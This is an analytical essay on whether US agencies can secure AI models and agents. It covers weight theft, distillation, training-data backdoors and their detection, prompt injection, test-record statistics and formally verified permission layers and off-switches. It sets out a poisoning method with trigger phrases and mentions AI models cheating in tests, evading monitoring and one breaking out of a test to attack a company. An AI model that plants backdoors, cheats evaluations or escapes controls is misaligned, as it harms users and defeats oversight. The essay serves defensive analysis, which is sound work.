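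*DARPA's HACMS Program*, by the programme's founding manager, Kathleen Fisher, describes three 18-month phases, each ending with another attack. The red team had the source code and took part in design meetings. The organisers let the attackers run their own programs, with full administrator rights, inside the camera's compartment, but they still couldn't disrupt the rebuilt vehicles. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable flaw in any of the re-engineered parts. In flight tests, the final helicopter also withstood an infected USB device and sabotaged camera software. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team reports that nobody succeeded.

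Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* says HACMS proved "unequivocally" that the two aircraft could be protected from attack. But Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, including one to crash the aircraft, so an attacker who steals an operator's identity can do whatever the operator can. They also could not prevent radio jamming. The helicopter's flight computer still ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. A skilled team's failure to break a system is good evidence that breaking it is hard, but not that it is impossible.

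HACMS is also only indirect evidence about the agencies' own engineering. DARPA chose the problem and paid for the work, but companies and universities did most of the building, and seL4 came from a research group in Australia. The armed forces have been slow to follow up on HACMS. Years later, the Air Force became the first service to pick a weapon, the MQ-9 Reaper drone, for a trial of DARPA's tools for making software secure.

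### A free tool from the NSA

The NSA built Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) with outside partners and released it for free in December 2000. On an ordinary Linux computer, a program can usually do anything that the user running it can do, so an attacker who takes over a web server may reach much more than web pages. SELinux labels every program and file and enforces central rules about which programs may access which files. A hijacked web server can still read its web pages but not the password file, even if it is running with administrator rights.

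Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, asked for a general interface that would let people choose between the NSA's design, SELinux, and rival security systems. SELinux entered the main version of Linux in 2003 as one of the options. Google has required it on new versions of Android since 2014, so it now helps protect billions of phones. Anyone can read the code, which matters because many cryptographers suspect the NSA of having weakened an encryption standard.

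SELinux contains the damage from a flaw but does not remove the flaw. An attacker who compromises the core of Linux can bypass it, and its rules are complicated enough that many administrators turn it off. It is still the closest precedent for what Aguirre proposes, because a spy agency made a defensive tool that benefited the public.

### Weapons that failed their tests

Most of what the military buys has a much worse record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that nearly all the major weapon programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could stop them carrying out their missions. One test team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another team, of two testers, got into a system in an hour and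 had full control within a day.

The testers mostly used simple methods, such as looking up default passwords on the internet. One team worked unnoticed for several weeks. On another system the intrusion alarm went off, but operators ignored it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a weapon to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

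GAO was looking at weapons still under development, so some of these problems may have been fixed before the weapons entered service. But the tests probably missed many others, because most lasted only days or weeks, while a foreign intelligence service could spend years on a target. Many programme officials nevertheless believed that their systems were secure. At one agency, officials could not point to any test results and instead listed the security controls they had installed.

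The latest evidence is discouraging, though it covers whether and when programmes test their cybersecurity, not whether the weapons have become easier to hack. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that fewer major programmes were completing cybersecurity assessments before key events than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster buying route, 4 of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to another route, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. The programme to replace the radar on the B-52, a nuclear bomber, plans to run two key cybersecurity tests only after production has started. These findings suggest that the Pentagon will discover some flaws when they are expensive to fix.

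### Breaches of the government's own systems

A major theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management came to light in 2015. According to GAO, attackers logged in with a contractor's credentials and stayed in the office's systems for at least 14 months. They took personnel files on 4.2 million government employees, background information for security clearances on 21 million people, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The office is a civilian agency, so the breach is weak evidence of how well the NSA builds secure systems. But the military and the intelligence services had relied on this badly defended office to hold files on people they trusted with secrets.

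Later breaches affected the agencies more directly. In 2016 unknown people began publishing hacking tools they had taken from the NSA. In July 2025 the Department of Energy confirmed that attackers had used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach some of the department's systems, including some at the agency that designs nuclear weapons. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, Starks (2026) reported on 24 November that hackers had got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse public information. An anonymous source told him that the attackers had not reached classified networks. In *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, DiMolfetta (2026) also quoted an anonymous source, who said the same and added that the disruption was over. The CIA declined to comment.

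Starks also counts two recent intrusions at the FBI and one at the NSA. The NSA case looks doubtful, since it seems to refer to one of November's technology outages, and officials said cyberattacks did not directly cause them.

Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an intruder in an unclassified system could still learn what analysts were searching for, and so what American intelligence cared about and what it was missing. He also said such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the internet to work.

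### What the successes had in common

HACMS and the nuclear engineers did better than the weapons programmes in GAO's 2018 audit, probably because they spent their time and money on security from the beginning. GAO found that the Pentagon had until recently not made security a priority for most weapons. Bigger budgets and longer schedules are not enough to explain the difference. Governments protected nuclear weapons almost regardless of cost, but the weapons GAO audited also belonged to a portfolio worth $1.66 trillion. HACMS took four and a half years, while major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability.

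A secure system doesn't seem to need a single owner either. The Department of Defense and the Department of Energy share responsibility for nuclear weapons, and several organisations worked on HACMS. Sharing responsibility may even help if each side checks the other's work. It seems to matter more that somebody has to act when a tester finds a flaw. The HACMS engineers used the red team's findings to improve the next version, while the programme with 20 known flaws fixed only one and blamed its contractor.

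The systems differ most clearly in how much each had to do and how many ways there were into it. A PAL has to recognise the right code. The rebuilt helicopter had to recognise a valid command and isolate the camera software from everything else. SELinux has a harder job because it controls access across a whole general-purpose computer, and the resulting complexity is its main weakness. A modern weapon may have radios, radar receivers, maintenance ports and links to other networks, and experts told GAO that programmes often didn't understand all the ways information flowed in and out.

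This explanation somewhat weakens Aguirre's argument. If the agencies succeed mainly when a problem is small and well defined, other competent engineers might succeed at the same problems. The agencies' contribution would then be to pay for more security than a commercial customer would and to supply skilled attackers. That would be valuable, but less so than a general talent for building secure systems.

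The successful projects also had more time than the Pentagon now thinks it has. Sutton (2026), the department's assistant secretary for cyber policy, promised in *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* to stop treating security as "an afterthought". She also said the department now needs to buy tools in weeks or months, instead of the years it used to take. HACMS needed 18 months for each round of design and attack, by which time an AI model would probably be out of date.

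### The successes nobody hears about

This record may be biased against the agencies, because breaches get reported, while the owners of an intelligence network that has kept everyone out for twenty years wouldn't advertise it. This may be especially true of the NSA's encryption equipment and the classified networks. If the anonymous sources are right, the November hackers got into the internet-facing system but not the secret ones.

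But secrecy hides failures too. GAO reported that the military typically classifies flaws in weapons already in service as Top Secret or higher, so GAO left details out of its audit. The 2018 finding covers nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing over several years, so there can't be many hidden successes among them.

Secrecy can also make the engineering worse. Some experts told GAO that designers repeat flawed designs because nobody has told them the designs failed elsewhere. Pentagon officials who studied flaws in one weapon were not allowed to share the specifics with other programmes. So even insiders may not know how good the agencies' record is. Hidden successes are a reason to be less certain when judging the agencies, but they don't justify much confidence in them, since outsiders don't know how many there are.

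### Which AI systems look like the successes

By these standards, the agencies are most likely to succeed in securing the equipment around an AI model. A vault for the model's weights can have a short specification: approved requests go in, answers come out, and the weights stay inside. A chip that won't run without authorisation would be much like a PAL, and Aguirre's list includes security mechanisms of this kind. A gate that blocks any command outside an approved list would do a similar job to the helicopter's mission computer. The comparison with nuclear weapons is still imperfect, because a weapon is locked nearly all the time, while a useful model answers requests all day.

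A small model that does one task, such as flagging suspicious traffic, on a closed network is an intermediate case. Nobody can read what it has learned, but engineers can restrict what goes into it and what its output can affect.

A frontier agent that reads email, browses the web and runs code looks much more like the failures. It has no short specification, attackers can reach it in many ways, and its developer may replace it within months. Organisations could still treat one as HACMS treated the camera software, by assuming that it might be hostile and protecting everything else from it. This works as long as the agent needs no more authority than the camera software did. But organisations mostly want agents to take over work that requires authority, and the HACMS design trusted every command from an authorised user. Once an agent has an operator's permissions, the compartments no longer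 stop it from misusing those permissions, so security depends on how the model behaves.

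## Protecting AI models from theft and sabotage

Guarding a model's weights is a more familiar job for a security agency than making an AI agent behave well. The weights are a file, and agencies have spent decades keeping files away from foreign spies, so this is where their skill is most likely to apply to AI. But an attacker can do a lot of damage without touching the weights, and the agencies' experience helps less against some of these other attacks.

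### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the main target for thieves, but the size of the file helps the defender. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, while a written answer takes up a few thousand bytes. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, with little effect on its customers. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than eleven days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was using such limits.

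Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. RAND, in a report that extends its earlier work on weights, calls these methods "algorithmic insights" and notes that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Limits on outgoing data will not stop an engineer from taking that knowledge to a new job.

An attacker can also copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, corrupt the data it learns from, or tamper with the chips that run it.

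### RAND's five levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that most people in the field now use as a standard. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, and roughly estimates the size of each attacker's operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
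| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

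Level 4 should be enough against a foreign intelligence service that has many other targets. Level 5 is meant to stop one of the world's best services when stealing this model is one of its top priorities. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to get at the weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. Defenders have to guard against all of them, because strong encryption is little use if an administrator will sell the key.

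The RAND researchers thought level 5 would require help from the national security community. Much of the visible progress since then has been in planning. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026) contains 43 controls and builds on the catalogue that US federal agencies already use for their own systems. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead, and it aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

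No leading developer seems to publish an independent rating of itself against these levels. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research group FAR.AI, a specialist said that nobody publicly states which levels developers have reached, but guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. If this is about right, a skilled criminal gang might fail to steal a frontier model, but a foreign intelligence service would have a fair chance even without making the theft a top priority.

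A company also needs stronger defences over time to stay at the same level. Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with few resources. An operation that needed ten experts in 2024 may soon need two, so a company that doesn't improve its defences can drop a level.

### Security inside the chips

A company can encrypt its model's weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. "Confidential computing" is meant to protect the weights during use by keeping them in memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. The owner's server releases the decryption key only after checking a signed statement from the chip of what hardware and software it is running, a process called attestation. If someone has changed the software, the statement no longer matches the expected one and the server withholds the key.

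Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, already sells data-centre chips with this feature, but the feature has known weaknesses. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment. They attached a device to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that sign the statements. They could then forge statements, including ones for Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it cannot be done remotely. Confidential computing reduces the need to trust administrators, but data centres still need physical security.

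Other mechanisms would control where a chip works, or whether it works at all. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, provided nobody has extracted its key. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported chips. That December, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could check a chip's location.

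The least developed of these ideas seems to be a chip that shuts down unless it keeps receiving authorisation, similar to the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nvidia objected in August 2025 that kill switches would help hackers. That is a fair worry if one stolen code could disable every chip, but designers could give each chip its own code, as weapons designers did.

### Copying a model through its answers

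Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do it legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A rival can distil someone else's model by buying access to it, asking it millions of questions and training on the replies. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

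The main official account of this is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. They think the Chinese government probably knew. According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among their developers, and sent requests through proxy services called "transfer stations" to get round American companies' regional restrictions. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another.

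The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. The most likely explanation is careless dating, and the general accusation may well be right. Still, people who can't see the intelligence behind the accusation have few ways to check it other than through details like these dates.

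Level 5 security would not stop distillation, because the copier gets access to the model in the same way as customers do. The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, and to share information with other developers and cloud companies. A signals intelligence agency should be good at finding connections in this information, such as a single buyer controlling forty accounts at three companies that may look innocent separately.

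They also recommend subtly altering the answers suspected copiers receive, so that the copied data is less useful. This is harder to reconcile with trustworthy AI, because a customer whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers without being told, and might rely on them.

### What only a state can add

AI companies can afford excellent engineers, but they can't legally intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, so a company may learn that it is a target only after a spy is inside. Companies also can't search classified records for a job applicant's foreign contacts. States have long experience of building sites that stop stray radio signals from leaking secrets, and of protecting them with guards who are allowed to use force. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a plan, due by 3 September 2026, for high-security AI computing facilities, but building them depends on Congress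 providing the money.

The government's own security failures are a reason for some caution. A level 5 site has to withstand an attacker about as capable as the NSA, and the NSA lost hacking tools to unknown people in 2016. Vetting also creates files that foreign spies want, as the theft of clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management showed. But a developer at level 2 or 3 would gain a good deal from even an imperfect partner that knows which foreign service is trying to get in and how that service usually works.

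NSPM-11 also set up a way to provide this help. The White House told the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, using the NSA's AI security unit. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems to find their weaknesses;
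- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and digital protection for data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

No company has to join or reach any particular security level, and no agency has to supply any particular item on the list.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced that it met the deadline. The distillation advisory came out before then, but a public advisory isn't evidence of a partnership. The clearest evidence came on 8 December, in an NSA statement that Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs on a common defence. Some partnerships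 therefore probably exist, but the passages that Lotz quotes name no company and give no starting date, so outsiders can't tell whether the partnerships began on time or how much of the list they cover.

### Planting a backdoor

A saboteur wants the owner to keep using the model, so the sabotage has to go unnoticed. One method is to poison the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous number of documents. If a few of those documents always follow an odd phrase with a certain kind of text, the model learns to connect the two. It behaves normally until somebody types the phrase, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the sabotage. Developers take much of their data from the public web, where almost anyone can publish poisoned documents.

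*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however much data a model trains on. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

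The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. The standard training set contained about 20 tokens for each parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

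The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by the rise in "perplexity", which shows how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text, and the successful attacks ended above 200. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. One plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text in their training data.

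Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, but the team also tested other behaviour. They trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model further so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger then made the model comply with them. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

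A set of 250 poisoned web pages might not compromise a frontier model. The largest model in the study was tiny by 2026 standards, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the English-to-German backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the pages past any filters the developer uses. But developers can no longer count on a large training set to dilute the poison.

The NSA's AI unit published joint guidance on securing training data in May 2025. Its recommendations include recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. These traditional security methods work against someone who alters a file after the developer has collected it, but they don't help if the author of a web page wrote it to poison training data, because the signature on that page will be valid.

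### Looking for a backdoor afterwards

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. Most users see only the finished model, not how its developer trained it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports the programme's final results.

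NIST trained batches of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Teams from companies and universities wrote detectors, and testers ran these on models the teams had never seen. The two most successful methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion reconstructs the phrase or image that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably more successful.

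The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best teams all scored 1, but every trigger in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the score fell to about 0.5 in the worst case.

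An attacker might accept an unreliable trigger, because one that works a fifth of the time has about a 99 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. So weak backdoors are not always hard to find. But a detector's perfect score in one test is weak evidence of how it will do in the next.

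False alarms were another problem. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which a detector can mistake for backdoors. An attacker may also be able to exploit these shortcuts like backdoors. If one model in a thousand had a planted backdoor and a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real backdoor.

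Even when a detector correctly finds a backdoor, nobody can reliably remove it without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues found ways to weaken backdoors, but no way to be sure that a model was free of them. Their work also did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents, so it left out every frontier system. IARPA deserves credit for starting so early, but six years later the intelligence agencies still had no published test that could certify a frontier model as free of backdoors.

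For now, prevention looks more promising than detection. A developer can limit who may change the training data, record every change and require two people to approve each one. The agencies know how to run these controls well, and the controls work best against insiders and intruders. They protect much less against poisoned data from the open web, or against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the finished model's input.

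### Secrecy and research

Tighter security might slow research and keep out the people who check that research. The harm depends on what the agencies protect. Few researchers need to take a copy of a model's weights off site, so securing them does little harm to science. Protecting training methods does more, because it means restricting what researchers may publish and whom they may talk to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the challenge as reaching level 5 "while also maintaining productivity and national competitiveness".

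Measures to protect AI research can also give the government control over it, as a dispute in December 2026 showed. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report, described rules that the NSA was reportedly considering for AI research on cryptography. Researchers doing sensitive work would need government security clearances, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters had also reported that AI labs paused work in the field under pressure from the agency. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". A clearance requirement would shut out most academic cryptographers, who are best placed to find mistakes, although there is a case for care with results that could break the world's encryption.

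Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can keep insisting that only they know enough to make decisions, and nobody outside can show otherwise. He contrasts this with what happened after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, got the job of working out what had gone wrong.

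Strong security doesn't strictly require excluding outside groups. Most evaluators can do their work by questioning a model and watching what it does, without taking a copy. Those who need to study the weights could work inside the secure site. TrojAI is an encouraging precedent, since an intelligence agency released the project's datasets and had a public leaderboard. The greater risk is that an agency with the power to exclude outsiders will do so because it is convenient.

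### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, are only some months behind the best closed ones. Level 5 security can't protect weights that are already public. Leicht adds that the filters which make closed models safer to release will never work for open ones, because users can remove them with further training. On this view, a developer might spend heavily on guarding a model and see an equally capable one become free within a year.

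This is a strong objection to any claim that guarding weights will permanently keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, but a weaker one if the aim is only to delay their spread. A few months could be enough to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, if people use the time. How far open models lag may also depend partly on security. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If so, blocking distillation would make open models fall further behind, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

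Protection from sabotage matters regardless of which models people can download. A hospital that relies on a closed model needs to know that nobody has tampered with it. Users of open-weight models need that assurance even more, because they usually had no control over the training and often can't find out what went into it. A reliable way to detect backdoors would help both groups, and an agency could publish it without revealing secrets about its own systems.

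## Making an AI system's behaviour dependable

A model may do something its owner never wanted even if nobody has stolen or altered its weights. Securing a system usually starts with a specification, which states what the system must and must not do. The specification for a lock on a nuclear weapon fits in a sentence. But an agent that answers an embassy's email has a job something like "deal sensibly with reasonable requests", and nobody can write out what that means for every message that might arrive. Its developer can train it to behave better on average, but it may still answer the same request differently on different days.

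American security standards were written for software that is more predictable than AI agents, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Its March comment to NIST, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), identifies gaps in three of NIST's main frameworks. One offers no way to control what an agent may do when it uses an outside tool. Another assumes that administrators can log each action and attribute it to someone, which is hard when agents start other agents. FDD wants NIST to update the frameworks but keep their basic approach. That seems sensible, because limiting access and keeping logs are as useful with agents as with other software.

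### Instructions hidden in data

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, which doesn't require breaking into anything. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, an applicant can hide a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him.

This resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and the database runs the command. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent fix. He is a technical director at Britain's NCSC, which publishes only his first name and initial. He explains that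 the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV reach the model as a single run of text, and the model processes all of it in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or put tags around the outside material. These measures make attacks harder, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and other text, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

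This argument applies to current language models, and a future model might keep instructions and data separate. But agencies are adopting current models, and FDD notes that OpenAI has also acknowledged the heightened risk for AI agents.

The success rate of attacks on 2026 models depends on the model, the safeguards around it and how often the attacker can try. If 1 per cent of malicious messages worked, independently of one another, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. A jailbreak is text that a user writes to get a model past its own limits, unlike prompt injection, where the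 user is often the victim. Both attacks rely on text overriding what the developer intended, so AISI's result is a reason to doubt any product that claims to stop either.

Attackers also have many places to put their text. FDD cites a security company's study of ClawHub, an open marketplace where people download extra skills for their agents. The study found that 824 of about 10,700 skills, roughly one in 13, were harmful or did things that users had not authorised.

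David C recommends treating a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that has authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who has none. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so the practical aim is to limit the damage. He likes a rule that two programmers worked out online, under which a model processing somebody's information has only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email couldn't open personnel files, and ordinary code would enforce this however persuasive the email was. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

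This good advice came from part of an intelligence agency, which is some evidence that the agencies' skill carries over to AI. The skill is in identifying the weakness and containing it, since nobody knows how to eliminate it. The rule would also limit the agencies' own use of AI agents. Much of what an intelligence analyst reads comes from strangers, some of them hostile, so an agent that lost its privileges whenever it read such material could do only part of an analyst's job.

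### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose an agency gives an AI agent 3,000 realistic tasks and the agent completes them all without a serious error. If the probability of a serious error on each task is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent and lower when *p* is higher. The agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At 50,000 tasks a day, that still allows up to about 50 serious errors a day on average.

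A quick way to get the limit is to divide three by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95 per cent confidence | Failures this allows at 50,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 500 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 50 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 5 a day |
| 150,000 | 0.002 per cent | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 1 every 20 days |

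One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent, or 79 failures a day. To show that a system meets even the looser end of the strictest engineering grade, a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, an agency would need 30,000 runs without a failure. That is feasible when the tasks are short and a computer can mark the answers, but much harder when each task takes hours and an expert has to judge the result.

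These limits also hold only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, one run doesn't affect another, and the testers notice every failure. The last condition is doubtful for frontier models. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a run that looks like a success may not be one. The institute also found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A test that uses little computing power may therefore miss something that an attacker with more of it could make the same model do.

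These limits don't apply to an attacker, because he chooses the inputs. If an odd sentence that appears in one ordinary document in ten million makes the agent forward confidential files, the 3,000 test runs would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can put it in every message. The agencies can hire people to search for such sentences, and are probably better at this than most organisations. But 3,000 failed attacks only show that those attackers rarely succeed with those methods.

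### Official test methods

In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The methods must include ways to check that a high-security system still conforms after approval. This is useful because test results for one version of a model may be a poor guide to the version that replaces it a few months later. The deadline was for sending drafts to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review them before any publication, so the agencies could have met it without the public seeing anything.

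The agencies had the same deadline for a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, including baseline security practices. The White House also wanted plans for an AI test range, a place to try out systems for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

The civilian side has been more visible. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST announced in July, will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If "exclusive" means that developers have never seen the data, they can't train their models on the answers, a common problem with public tests. But a performance grade is closer to an average than to a limit on a model's worst behaviour. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in a separate, voluntary model-testing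 programme. The agency's deputy director did not name the participants.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists several subjects for future work, including how to monitor systems and collect evidence, and how to divide responsibility between a model's developer, the organisation that deploys it and its users. The report was published in November, after a workshop in May that more than 400 people attended. An agency can hardly certify an AI agent as dependable before somebody has decided who must act when it misbehaves.

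### What engineers can prove

Mathematical proof avoids the main weakness of testing because it covers every input, including those no attacker has thought of yet. In formal verification, engineers describe both the specification and the system's behaviour in mathematics. They then prove that every behaviour in the description satisfies the specification, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The HACMS helicopter depended on an operating-system core that engineers had verified this way.

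Writing the proof used to take experts a very long time, and AI has changed this. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People can accept the result without reading all those lines, as long as they trust the checking program and make sure that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis.

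Mathematicians had agreed on that statement long before anyone could prove it. For an AI system, someone first has to write the statement to be proved, and the difficulty depends on the property it describes.

A permission layer is one of the easier cases. It is a small, ordinary program that every action of the agent must pass through before it affects anything outside. A rule might allow email only to addresses on an approved list. Engineers could prove that the layer never sends email to any other address, whatever sequence of requests it receives. They don't have to understand the agent, because the proof covers anything it could request. The result holds even if the agent has a backdoor, has been manipulated by a prompt injection or is much cleverer than the engineers.

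The off-switch that Aguirre wants could work similarly. Engineers would prove that after an authorised person sends the stop signal, the layer lets no further action through. This looks feasible now, and it is the kind of small, well-defined problem on which state-funded security engineering has done best.

Such a proof holds only if the hardware behaves as the engineers described and the agent has no way around the layer. The off-switch also fails if a copy of the agent is running somewhere else. The American guidance of October 2026 tells operators to look for channels through which an agent could copy its weights or run without monitoring.

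The larger difficulty is that many harms have no precise definition. A permission layer can check the address on an email, but it can't detect whether the email misleads the person who receives it. To prove that an agent is harmless, engineers would first have to define harm mathematically for every situation the agent might meet. Nobody can do this yet, and better proof software doesn't help without such a definition. Engineers have proved facts about some small neural networks, such as ones that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, but the inputs to those networks are a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and everyone can agree on what counts as a wrong answer.

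Automated proof may also create a new risk. When told to verify a program, a model that cheats in tests might prove a weaker statement than the one people wanted. Someone has to settle the exact statement in advance and read it carefully afterwards. Fortunately, the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and security engineers are practised at spotting what a rule has left out.

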